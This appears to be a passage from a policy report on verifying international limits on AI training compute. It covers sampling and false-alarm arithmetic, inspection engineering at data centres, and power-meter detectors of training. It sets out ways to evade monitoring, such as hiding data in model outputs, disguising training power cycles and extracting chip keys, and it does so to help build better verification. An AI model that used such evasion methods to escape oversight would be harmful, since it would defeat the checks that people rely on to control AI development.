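| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships: agreements with little or no inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone" and predict that AI belongs there, which would make efforts to control it "insurmountable". But they left components such as microprocessors out of their data, so they never tested AI chips. They also had in mind a ban on military AI, which would require inspectors to work out what a system is for, whereas a compute threshold only requires them to establish how large a training run was.

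The threshold makes detection easier, but inspections could still expose secrets, since one cluster may serve both a commercial laboratory and an intelligence agency. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) suggests that states could reduce this risk with fairly minor efforts, such as separating the clusters that train the most advanced models from those that run AI for the military. Separation would protect the secrets, but states would then want the military clusters exempted from inspection, which raises the same problem as Iraq's palaces.

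### Better analysis and filtered outputs

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues that AI makes the trade-off harder to escape. His reference case in *Proving the Negative* (2026) is an agreement between the United States and China. Each would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of compute on the covered chips, and let the run be monitored. Daley assumes that both governments want warning of what the other is doing. A government that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

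In Daley's account, a better monitor can make agreement less likely, because the analysis that detects a forbidden run can also reveal other information. Records of chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is, especially when combined with satellite images and hiring records. Rivals could also store the data and analyse them years later with better systems. The inspected state therefore restricts what it hands over, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which renews the fear of spying.

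This argument depends on what inspectors receive. Suppose the instruments at a cluster feed a sealed computer, which reports once a week, on a fixed schedule, whether the recorded work matches the declarations. Each answer carries at most one bit. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that no analysis of an output can extract more about a secret than the output contains. A rival who combines a year of answers with everything else it knows gains at most 52 bits from them, and much less if the answer is always "matches". Future AI systems can't raise that limit. When outputs are this narrow, better analysis inside the sealed computer improves detection without making espionage easier.

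Other parts of Daley's argument still hold. His reference case requires each party to announce its large runs, and a filter on the instruments cannot hide what those declarations reveal. As *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out, nothing can remove the trade-off when the information needed to verify compliance is itself sensitive. The parties could send their declarations only to a neutral secretariat, but they would have to trust it to keep the information secret, and Iraq's experience with UNSCOM would give them reason to doubt that it would.

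Inspectors must also know that the filter receives genuine data, and the operator must know that it releases only what it is supposed to. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* calls the operator's half of this "demonstrable control". In its example, the host can fix where a camera points and how sharp its pictures are, but can't check what a human inspector remembers. Daley wants every monitoring channel designed on this principle, but he considers it a conjecture that anyone could do so for frontier computing against a hostile state.

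A bare "matches" result will not satisfy people who doubt the filter, either. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and Daley notes that neither came from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Filtering therefore breaks only one link in Daley's loop, from better analysis to better spying, and only at declared sites. His argument is therefore strong against handing over raw data but weaker against inspection itself.

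The filter also stops protecting the operator once it returns "doesn't match", because inspectors then need a closer look. How much an honest operator must reveal therefore depends heavily on how often the system raises false alarms.

### Random checks

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) plans for a "covert adversary", a party that cheats only where it expects not to be caught. Inspectors can deter such a party without examining everything. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, made a similar point about the INF Treaty in 1988, when he told senators there was no such thing as "absolute, 100 percent verification".

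Random checks are a cheap way to get a high chance of detection. Suppose that an operator has stored records of all its computing and has misreported a share p of them. One random check misses the false records with probability 1 − p. If inspectors make k checks, all of them miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies random sampling to recordings of the traffic in and out of a data centre. If the operator misreports 0.1% of records and inspectors check 3,200, the chance that every check misses is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%, so inspectors catch the operator with 96% probability. That probability falls to 27% if the operator misreports only 0.01% of records. The total number of records does not matter as long as it is much larger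 than the sample.

The formula rests on four assumptions:

- **The operator cannot predict the sample.** If it can, it will make sure that those records are clean.
- **The records are complete.** Checks on stored records can't find work that nobody recorded.
- **Each check always recognises a false record.** If it does so only half the time, the 96% falls to 80%.
- **No check flags an honest record.** If each one wrongly flags an honest record 0.1% of the time, 3,200 checks will raise at least one false alarm against a fully honest operator with 96% probability, by the same formula.

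Cankaya and colleagues deal only with how to capture the evidence and leave the last two for others to solve. To check a record, someone has to repeat the computation and compare the results, but repeated AI computations do not always match exactly.

The formula also counts records, while a threshold limits FLOP. An operator could put an entire forbidden run into a few very large records, and a sample that treats all records equally would probably miss them. Inspectors should instead divide the work into pieces of equal compute and sample those. In the earlier example, the cluster declared 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If 10²⁵ of that was a forbidden run, the misreported share is 32%, and eight checks would find it with 95% probability. If a violation of the same size were spread over a hundred such clusters, inspectors would need about 930 checks in total. Sampling therefore works well for catching large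 violations in recorded work, which is what a compute threshold requires.

Random sampling works badly for choosing which sites to visit. If one of 1,000 sites is cheating, inspectors have to visit 950 to have a 95% chance of reaching it.

### False alarms

Since inspectors can't visit every site, they might use an automatic test to decide where to go. Take one that catches 87% of violators and wrongly flags 0.1% of compliant sites. Those figures come from simulations of power meters by Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds excellent, but suppose that one site in 1,000 cheats. For every 100,000 sites:

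- 100 cheat, and the test catches 87 of them.
- 99,900 comply, and the test flags 0.1% of them, or about 100.
- There are therefore about 187 alarms, and 87 of them, or 47%, are correct.

More than half of the accused operators would be innocent, but the real number of sites is much smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. At 1,000 sites, inspectors could expect about one cheat and one false alarm in each round of testing. They could investigate both, as long as nobody treated an alarm as proof of cheating.

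A second test changes the result if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose it has the same error rates and inspectors act only when both tests flag a site. The second test catches about 76 of the 87 violators caught by the first, and flags an average of 0.1 of the 100 innocent sites the first flagged, so 99.9% of the double alarms are correct. However, 24 of the 100 violators now escape instead of 13. If inspectors acted when either test flagged a site, they would catch 98 violators but accuse about 200 innocent operators, and only 33% of alarms would be correct.

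The results also depend on how common cheating is:

| Share of sites that cheat | Alarms that are correct, one test | Alarms that are correct, both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 98.7% |

Nobody knows what share of parties would cheat on an AI training agreement, because no such agreement exists. Models of cheating therefore assume a rate. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) assumes that a state attempts to break out at a rate of 0.05 a year, and that inspectors have a 50% chance of detection when the tools for finding and hiding weapons are evenly matched. The chance of at least one attempt in ten years is 39% at that rate and 63% at twice that rate. The share of cheats also depends on the inspectorate. If inspection deters most of them, most of the remaining alarms will be false, and an effective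 inspectorate will look incompetent.

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the two tests are independent. Kimpson and colleagues list innocent loads that could trip their test, including large batches of routine work that an existing model runs in regular cycles. A second power meter would probably react to the same loads. If half of the innocent sites that trip the first test also trip the second, only 60% of the double alarms are correct, instead of 99.9%. A disguise that works against one meter may well work against the other too. The second test should therefore rely on different evidence, such as a random check of the site's stored records.

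Error rates can also change without anyone noticing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) set up one monitor with mismatched reference recordings. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarm on permitted work, so it appeared to work perfectly. Inspectors can expose this fault by testing the monitor on a job they know to be training.

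The usual answer to false alarms is to check in two stages. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) describes how inspection spacecraft could look for nuclear warheads on satellites. The first check has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would wrongly flag at most about ten satellites. A second spacecraft would clear them by coming closer or using a stronger beam. At a data centre, a closer second look would expose more secrets, so each false alarm would harm an honest operator's security. Coe and Vaynman's basic model omits this harm because it assumes that monitoring never produces false alarms. They add that a modest false-alarm rate would not change their results, but that deals become harder to sustain as the rate rises, because a state that complies might be punished anyway.

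### How fast inspectors have to be

Nuclear inspectors work with one standard for how much material matters and another for how soon they must notice that it is missing. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

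The time allowed for detecting a diversion should roughly correspond to the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts, according to glossary language quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built the facilities it needs, tested the processes and made the non-nuclear parts. Its traditional detection goals are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. But the agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so inspectors could meet the one-month goal and still arrive after the parts were made.

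For training compute, the threshold could serve as the significant quantity. The conversion time would be the time from the start of a forbidden training run until the developer has a model it can copy. The worst-case assumptions would be close to reality, since a leading developer already has the chips, data and tested code. The cluster in the earlier example would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, and one with ten times as many chips would need about three days.

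Unannounced visits are not a practical way to catch runs this short. To have a 95% chance of arriving during a 29-day run, inspectors would have to visit the site on about 36 random days a year. For the three-day run, they would have to visit on roughly two days out of three. An inspectorate therefore needs instruments that record continuously and someone who examines the results within days. Daley points out that a system gives no warning if it discovers a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

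A significant quantity of compute would also shrink over time, because training methods keep getting more efficient. Eight kilograms of plutonium, by contrast, will be as dangerous in ten years as they are now. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years to block the same models, and the cluster in the example would reach that lower limit in under four days. Inspectors would find the true rate hard to measure, because developers keep their best methods secret.

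Growth in the number of chips has a similar effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development during which states stop training better models but keep installing chips. The gap between the leader and the follower looks constant, but the follower would need less and less time to close it in secret. The leader's time to respond is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own work.

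Suppose catching up takes 120 days at the start of the pause, the follower's computing capacity doubles every year, and the leader needs 15 days to restart and another 30 to respond effectively. The leader's margin disappears after about 17 months, even if everyone complies. In the model, the growth of computing and the cost of monitoring affect this date more than any other input tested. A compute agreement should therefore set dates for revising both its threshold and its detection times, and limit the installation of new chips if the parties want it to last.

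## Engineering studies: equipment and access at a declared data centre

The calculations about sampling and false alarms assume that inspectors already have complete records and working instruments. Engineers have described how to get both at a declared data centre, where the operator admits that the chips exist and lets inspectors in. At the site from the earlier example, with 10,000 chips and a declared training run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days, inspectors would count and identify the chips, seal and film them, confirm their location, record what enters and leaves the site, select past work for checking, run it again in a secure facility, and report. They could start counting and sealing almost at once, but the methods for recording what enters and leaves and for re-running past work are still mostly proposals.

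### Counting and identifying the chips

Inspectors need to know that they have seen the whole building before they count anything. The IAEA compares nuclear plants with their declared designs and visits them during construction to look for hidden rooms and pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centres, where a hidden room could hold an undeclared cluster.

The inspectors then go through the halls with the operator's inventory. If each server holds eight chips, 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers. At ten minutes a server, six inspectors working eight-hour days would need a little over four days. One such count is manageable, but the world has many millions of AI chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford, describes frequent full counts as infeasible. It recommends one complete inspection at the start, followed by checks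 of random samples, equipment the operator has repaired, and anything another party has challenged.

Each chip needs an identity that its owner can't transfer to another chip. Printed serial numbers are easy to copy. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, contain a private key, a secret number used to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Gluing glitter to the hardware and photographing it is much cheaper, and nobody can reproduce the random pattern. A register would then link each identity to an owner and, if the parties agree, a location.

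An inspector who walks through a data centre sees its layout, equipment and cabling. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a paper by Oxford researchers, predicts that this will reveal few secrets beyond what the inspector came to see. That is plausible for a commercial site, but an army or intelligence agency may want to keep the number and location of its chips secret. The paper therefore calls for engineers to explore data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could examine and fit with monitors before the owner moved them to an undisclosed location.

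### Seals, cameras and location checks

A chip count is out of date as soon as somebody moves a chip. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors install cameras to check that declared chips stay where they are. Seals on servers and racks would add a second check. If the operator had broken 1% of the seals, inspecting 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one broken seal, by the sampling formula.

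A seal is tamper-evident, which means it shows that somebody got in but doesn't keep them out. Tamper-resistant hardware is designed to defeat the intruder, for example with an enclosure that erases its secret keys when opened. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and argues that a treaty should settle for tamper evidence. A state with a good semiconductor laboratory can probably get past any barrier on a single chip, but doing so on thousands of chips, one at a time, is economically implausible. This argument suits a compute threshold because a forbidden run needs thousands of chips.

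Inspectors find evidence of tampering only at their next inspection. With quarterly visits, that could be two months after the example cluster crossed the threshold. Cameras that transmit their pictures would shorten the delay, but the operator would have to accept a live feed from inside the site.

Honest operators will also have to break seals to repair hardware. Cankaya and colleagues cite figures from the training of Meta's Llama 3 model, which had about one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips has roughly five failures a day. A restart fixes some, but staff will still open servers far more often than inspectors visit. The mandate would need either a repair procedure, such as filming the work and keeping the removed parts, or an inspector who lives nearby.

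Between visits, inspectors can check roughly where the chips are by timing their replies to a server. The server, at a known location, sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem more distant, but can't make it seem closer. Replies to several servers narrow the area. The method can show that a chip has not been moved to another continent, but not which building it is in.

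It also fails if someone extracts the private key, because another device can then answer in the chip's name. The security of current chips would not stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this, according to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published both.)

### Recording what enters and leaves

Chips can be used for forbidden work without being moved, so inspectors need to check more than their location. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a way to record all the data that enter and leave a data centre without showing them to the inspectorate. It uses a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from the string or to find other data that produce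 the same one. The string therefore reveals practically nothing about the data, unless they are so predictable that someone can guess them and check the guess by hashing it.

The design works like this:

1. The operator routes every data connection with the outside world through a gateway at the edge of the site.
2. The gateway removes places where the operator could hide a message. Data travel in packets, and each packet has a header with technical details, some of which can be any number. The gateway overwrites these with random numbers and sends the packets out on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry much of a message either.
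3. A processor that the inspectorate controls computes hashes of the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the inspectorate, over a separate optical fibre. Both sides note the time.
4. The operator stores the original data for as long as the agreement requires.
5. Weeks or months later, the inspectorate picks some hashes and challenges the operator to produce the data behind them. The operator sends the data to a secure facility, where a computer hashes them again. If the result matches, these are the data that passed through the gateway.

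The operator has to be sure that the inspectorate's processor isn't sending out secrets along with the hashes. An optical splitter lets the operator check. It is a passive component that runs no software and divides the light in a fibre into two identical beams. One beam goes to the inspectorate and the other to the operator, who can recompute every hash and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Other splitters let each side monitor the other's components inside the gateway.

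The random numbers for the headers could also carry messages if one side chose them, so the two sides generate them jointly. Each side's device picks a string of bits and sends the other device a hash of that string, which commits the sender to its choice. Both then reveal their strings and combine them, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree. The result is random if at least one side chose its string at random.

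Each side relies on its own devices and checks the rest by watching the light, so neither has to trust a processor that the other could have tampered with. This is the design's best feature, because rival states would find it extremely hard to prove to each other that a processor has no hidden functions.

The operator would have to store a lot of data. A link that runs constantly at 100 gigabits a second carries about 97 petabytes (97 million gigabytes) in 90 days. Cankaya and colleagues still expect the storage to cost little compared with the data centre itself.

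So far, the gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation, which Cankaya and colleagues ran at about 39 megabits a second, some 2,500 times slower than one such link. Speed is probably the easier problem, since other engineers have already built devices that rewrite headers at 100 gigabits a second. It is harder to show that data can leave only through the gateway. That requires monitoring the building for radio signals and other hidden channels, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to others. They also leave aside undeclared sites, which would have no gateway. They designed it for a data centre that answers customers' queries, so a site used mainly for research might need different settings.

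Monitoring the gateway also doesn't show what happens inside the data centre, so it would miss a secret training run that breaks a limit on training compute as long as the results stay in the building. Inspectors would need to account for the chips' work separately, with power meters or with recorders on the internal cables. By Baker and colleagues' figures, the data passing a single recorder between servers could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so inspectors could keep only a random sample.

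An operator could also hide information in the answers that a model gives to customers. Models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and small rounding differences can change which token a model picks. Anyone checking the answers therefore has to tolerate slight variations, which the operator could use to encode data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bit could be hidden in each token. If each of the 10,000 chips in the example wrote 2,000 tokens a second, 2 megabits a second could leave unnoticed, enough to carry out a one-terabyte model in 46 days. At a site with 200,000 chips, it would take less than three days. These are worst cases, in which every chip is answering queries and the operator controls all the answers. But inspectors can rule out hidden data completely only if they can reproduce the answers exactly.

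### Running past work again

A matching hash proves that the operator has not changed a record since the gateway hashed it, but not that the record describes what the chips did. To check that, inspectors have to repeat some of the computation.

During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. Inspectors pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, load the earlier one, rerun the training with the same data and code, and check whether the result matches the later one. For a model already in use, they rerun a sample of past queries and compare the answers.

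Suppose the operator in the example saved 10,000 checkpoints, one every 13 minutes. Detecting a false account of about a third of the work requires repeating eight segments, as worked out earlier, which takes about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. A facility with 100 of the same chips would need a week. If the operator had saved only 1,000 checkpoints, each segment would be ten times longer and the same check would take ten weeks, too slow for a timely warning. However, saving checkpoints more often requires more storage. At one terabyte each, 10,000 checkpoints fill 10 petabytes.

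For this step the operator has to hand over its code, training data and model weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster" in which the inspectorate supplies and runs the computers in an inner room. The operator's side controls an outer room, where it blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and limits how much information goes out. *Verification for International AI Governance* instead proposes a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order", and neither facility has been built.

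Repeating AI work exactly is also difficult, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums among thousands of small units, and the order of the additions can depend on the software version or on which other queries the chip is handling.

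Cankaya and colleagues report that many systems already give identical answers if the hardware, software and way queries are grouped stay the same. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software for a leading model whose results do not depend on how queries are grouped. Operators would have to log all these details, which they now have little reason to do.

The inspectorate would also need the same type of chip as the operator, but may not trust that chip. An American inspector who reruns Chinese work on Huawei chips has to consider that the chips might detect the test. Baker and colleagues suggest translating the code to run on a trusted chip and accepting an approximate match. Simulating the suspect chip on trusted hardware would be more exact, but one of their interviewees estimated that it would take around 10,000 times as much computing.

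Even a perfect match leaves some doubt, because an operator might construct a record that reproduces correctly but does not describe the actual run. Researchers have proposed further tests. For example, the inspectorate could require starting weights and an order of training data that are verifiably random, so that the operator cannot choose them to suit a false record. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which combination of tests would be enough. A random order is also impossible when the model generates its own data during training, as in some reinforcement learning, where it learns from the results of its own attempts.

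Repeating the work also shows how fast an honest run should go, which may matter more for a threshold. The operator in the example says its chips reached 40% of peak speed. If the inspectors reach 50% with the same code, the declared run should have taken 72 days instead of 90, and the other 18 days could have been used for a secret run of up to 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The faster result would not prove that a secret run took place, since 10,000 chips lose more time waiting for each other than 100 do. Baker and colleagues list predicting a large cluster's best achievable speed as an unsolved problem.

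The final report could be very short. The secure facility might release only "matches" or "doesn't match" for each sample, and the inspectorate would add the chip count, any broken seals and the amount of computing left unexplained. Baker and colleagues consider three ways of running the tests. Fixed software leaks the least information but can't investigate unexpected results. Human auditors can investigate them, but they remember what they see. An AI auditor could also investigate, and the parties could wipe its memory afterwards, though they would first have to agree on an AI system they both trusted.

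### Whether to trust the chips' own records

Much of this equipment would be unnecessary if the chips could provide reliable data about themselves. Some already have the basic features. Secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip starts only with approved software. Confidential computing lets a chip run an agreed program on data that neither side can see, and sign the result. The H100 also has counters that record how many operations it performs.

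Researchers disagree about how far an inspectorate could rely on these features. *Verification for International AI Governance* treats confidential computing as one of its two main routes to verification, and says there is potential for a "rapid rollout" because leading chips already support it. Baker and colleagues agree that no other method gives such a full view of what a chip is doing, but doubt that the features in current and next-generation chips would resist a serious attack. They note that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Ansari says confidential computing still needs research before a treaty could depend on it.

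The disagreement is partly due to the dates of the sources. Ansari, citing a 2024 source, says that confidential computing does not yet work across many chips at once, which would mean it could not be used for any large training run. The Oxford researchers point out that Nvidia advertises its newer Blackwell chips as able to do this in large clusters.

The disagreement about security is more fundamental. Chip makers designed these features for cloud computing, to protect customers' data from other customers and from the company that owns the machines. An inspectorate would face an owner with a state's resources, physical possession of the chips and perhaps influence over the factory. The counters are easy to attack because engineers designed them for finding faults and made them accessible to the chip's control software.

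Inspectors cannot check every chip for alterations, because a leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and the only known way to examine them all is to strip off the layers one by one, which destroys the chip. Baker and colleagues think that inspectors could do this to a random sample, although they class it as ambitious. *Verification for International AI Governance* is more sceptical, because there is no known way to prove that the surviving chips are identical to the ones destroyed. How much this matters depends on the threat. A sample would probably include at least one of the thousands of altered chips needed for a secret training run, but it would almost certainly miss a single altered chip, which might be enough to leak a developer's secrets.

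For an agreement between rivals, the sceptics of built-in features have the better case. Ansari cites an estimate that new metering features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If the hardware then proved flawed, the parties might have to replace millions of chips. These features are worth using as additional evidence, but an inspectorate should not depend on them alone.

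A compromise is to put a separate, simpler processor next to each AI chip, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, and have it monitor everything that goes in and out. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. Ansari lists the idea as needing research and quotes its inventors' warning that strong physical security "could take several years".

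### Six layers that should fail separately

Because every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose using six layers at once. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could in principle carry out all four checks, from verifying declarations to searching for hidden sites, without help from the other layers.

| Layer | Evidence it provides | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Signed records of what each chip did | Chips that neither the maker nor the owner has compromised |
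| Network recorders | Data passing between chips or servers | Recorders that both sides accept, and traffic that inspectors can decrypt |
| Physical sensors | Power use, temperature and similar signals, combined with re-running samples | Accurate models of what honest work looks like |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Someone who knows, is willing to talk and can reach the inspectors safely |
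| Interviews | Contradictions and slips in what staff tell inspectors | Accomplices who can't all lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, cyber operations | Agencies that can get in and governments willing to act on what they learn |

The verification layers should fail independently because they depend on different things. A flaw in a chip's security features does not change how much electricity the chip draws, and disguising the power draw does not stop an unhappy engineer from reporting a violation. The human layers also protect the technical ones, since a state that wanted to sabotage the recorders would need people to design, install and conceal the changes, and any of them might talk. Many people work on frontier models. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini.

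The layers are only partly independent. The network and sensor layers would both send their data to a trusted cluster, so a state that compromised it could defeat both. All three human layers get weaker if the violator uses a small, loyal and closely watched team, which will become easier as AI does more of the engineering. Interviews and whistleblower programmes also need the state's cooperation, and *Verification for International AI Governance* warns that a state could keep knowledgeable staff away from inspectors.

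The chance that a violation goes undetected depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently. If each of the six layers misses 30% of violations and their failures are independent, a violation escapes all six 0.07% of the time. If they amount to only three independent layers, the figure is 2.7%, almost 40 times higher. Nobody has measured the layers' failure rates or how strongly their failures are correlated.

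### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that most of the methods they review need years of development, but argue that physical access can often replace immature technology. For example, inspectors can check the location of chips in person until the chips can verify it themselves. MIRI's summary says that such visits could begin almost immediately. *Verification for International AI Governance* seems to contradict this, rating rules on computing in data centres as not verifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Ansari sorts the 20 mechanisms into four grades, from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and physical inspection is the only verification method in the top grade.

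| Step | Access needed | What the operator reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count and identify chips | Every hall, once in full and then in part | Number and type of chips, layout, cabling | Inspection possible now; a chip register in the near term (Ansari) |
| Seal and film | Repeat visits, cameras on site | Repairs and movements of equipment | Simple versions possible now (Scher and Thiergart); secure enclosures need research (Ansari) |
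| Confirm location | A network connection to each chip | Rough location | Near term in software (Ansari) |
| Record traffic | A gateway on every outside line, and monitoring of the building | Hashes, then the contents of challenged records inside a secure facility | Software simulation only (Cankaya and colleagues) |
| Select and re-run work | Stored records and a facility that both sides trust | Code, data and weights, inside the facility only | Needs research (Ansari) |
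| Report | An agreed format for results | A few bits per sample, plus any unexplained computing | Depends on the re-running facility |

The three assessments are mostly compatible because they address different questions. To verify compliance with a compute threshold, inspectors need to know about both a site's hardware and the calculations it ran. Physical access is a good substitute for technology in counting chips, checking whether they have moved and tracing cables, but a poor one in determining what the chips calculated, because a rack looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' queries.

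Scher and Thiergart's most useful idea is to restrict a site's network so that it can answer queries but not carry out large training runs. Large training runs need very fast connections among all the chips, while a model that answers text queries needs them only within a small group. Inspectors could therefore require the operator to divide the site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between them. They could verify this by checking the cabling and network equipment, without seeing any code. The example site would become 79 groups, each too small for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in any reasonable time. This suits a site that the operator declares for answering queries, but not one with permission to train. The restriction may also become less effective, since Ansari notes that companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary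 internet connections.

The forecasts of how long the rest will take are informed guesses. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that engineers could design, build and install equipment outside the chips in as little as several months, but notes many open questions about the difficulty, cost and time of using it at scale. Ansari's grades, which come from published literature, describe how far a technology has developed, not how often it would catch a cheat, so nobody can turn "near-term" into a detection rate for the formulas in the last section. Baker and colleagues tried to think of ways around each method and found a plausible countermeasure for every one they came up with, but a state's specialists would have more time, more money and access to the actual equipment.

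None of these studies tested a complete system in a working data centre against a state determined to defeat it. Daily repairs, software updates, customers impatient with delays and staff who resent inspections all produce false alarms and excuses at such a site. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects first, then attacks by the best available specialists, and mass production only after that. A mandate could follow the same order, giving inspectors the right to enter, count and seal from the first day but making each technical method binding only after specialists from both sides had tried and failed to defeat it at a real site. The parties should also pay independent teams to attack the equipment, because a government that discovers a flaw has a reason to keep it secret.

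## Experiments: how well sensors detect training

In April 2026, Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training. Researchers have since published four tests of detectors that read the electrical behaviour of a chip or a whole site. The detectors caught almost all undisguised training. But three of the tests used one to eight chips and the fourth used simulated data, while an inspectorate would have to monitor sites with many thousands of chips.

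### Why training shows up in power use

In a large training run, thousands of chips each process part of a batch, exchange results, update the weights and start on the next batch. This cycle usually lasts about a second. The chips draw close to full power while computing and much less while exchanging results. An Nvidia H100's draw falls by about 80%, according to *EasyRider* (2026). Every chip waits for the slowest one, so their power draw rises and falls together. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) explains that the same swing appears at the power panels, substations and grid connection.

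Chips that answer customers' queries also draw more power at some moments than at others, but the queries arrive irregularly and the mix of work keeps changing, so their total power draw has no steady cycle. A detector can therefore look for a steady cycle as a sign of training.

*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes a year of recordings by the American utility Dominion, in which a data centre's load followed a pattern that repeated every 2.5 seconds. Grid engineers first mistook it for an instability in the grid. The recordings show that a computing cycle can reach the grid, but not that the work was training.

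### One meter for a whole site

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a single meter on a site's power supply could detect the training cycle. They had no recordings from a real site, so they adapted a model that Ko and Zhu had built to study effects on the grid in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). In the simulated site, one large training job takes 90% of peak power and eight smaller ones share the rest. In the compliant version, the large job answers queries instead of training.

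The length of a real cycle drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so the detector has to follow it. It borrows a method from sonar:

1. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. The contrast of a frequency is the logarithm of its strength divided by the frame's median.
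3. It searches for the path through the frames that stays on high-contrast frequencies without jumping about.

score = (total contrast along the path − number of frequency steps moved) / number of frames

A high score means a strong, slowly drifting cycle is present. The researchers set the alarm threshold at about 0.91 so that 1% of compliant five-minute recordings would exceed it.

When the operator hid nothing, the detector caught every run at moderate drift and 96% at the largest drift tested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% at moderate drift. A near-optimal test, given the exact statistics of both simulated loads, caught every run, so a better analysis of the same readings could add little.

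The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%, because averaging over a whole cycle removes most of the variation. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second.

### What disguise costs

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise that an operator could use to hide training, at 46 settings in total. At 43 of those settings, the detector caught at least 95% of five-minute recordings. The strongest disguise they found hid 73% of recordings. Since a real run lasts much longer than five minutes, they also added up the evidence over a day, with a threshold meant to give a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per run. The detector then caught 44% of the disguised runs within an hour and 87% within a day. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated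 days of compliant work.

Running the meter for months instead of a day would have caught few of the remaining 13%, because their evidence did not build up over time.

This disguise made training less efficient without slowing the chips down. In tests on a small language model, the operator needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after retuning. A related disguise required 267% more compute, and the detector caught every run that used it, each within six hours.

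With an overhead of 93%, the cluster in the earlier example would need 56 days to achieve what it could otherwise do with 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. The delay would give inspectors time and discourage a company that pays for its chips by the hour, but a government with spare chips might accept it. The overhead at frontier scale is unknown, since the test model had 30 million parameters and frontier models are thousands of times larger.

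### Other loads with the same cycle
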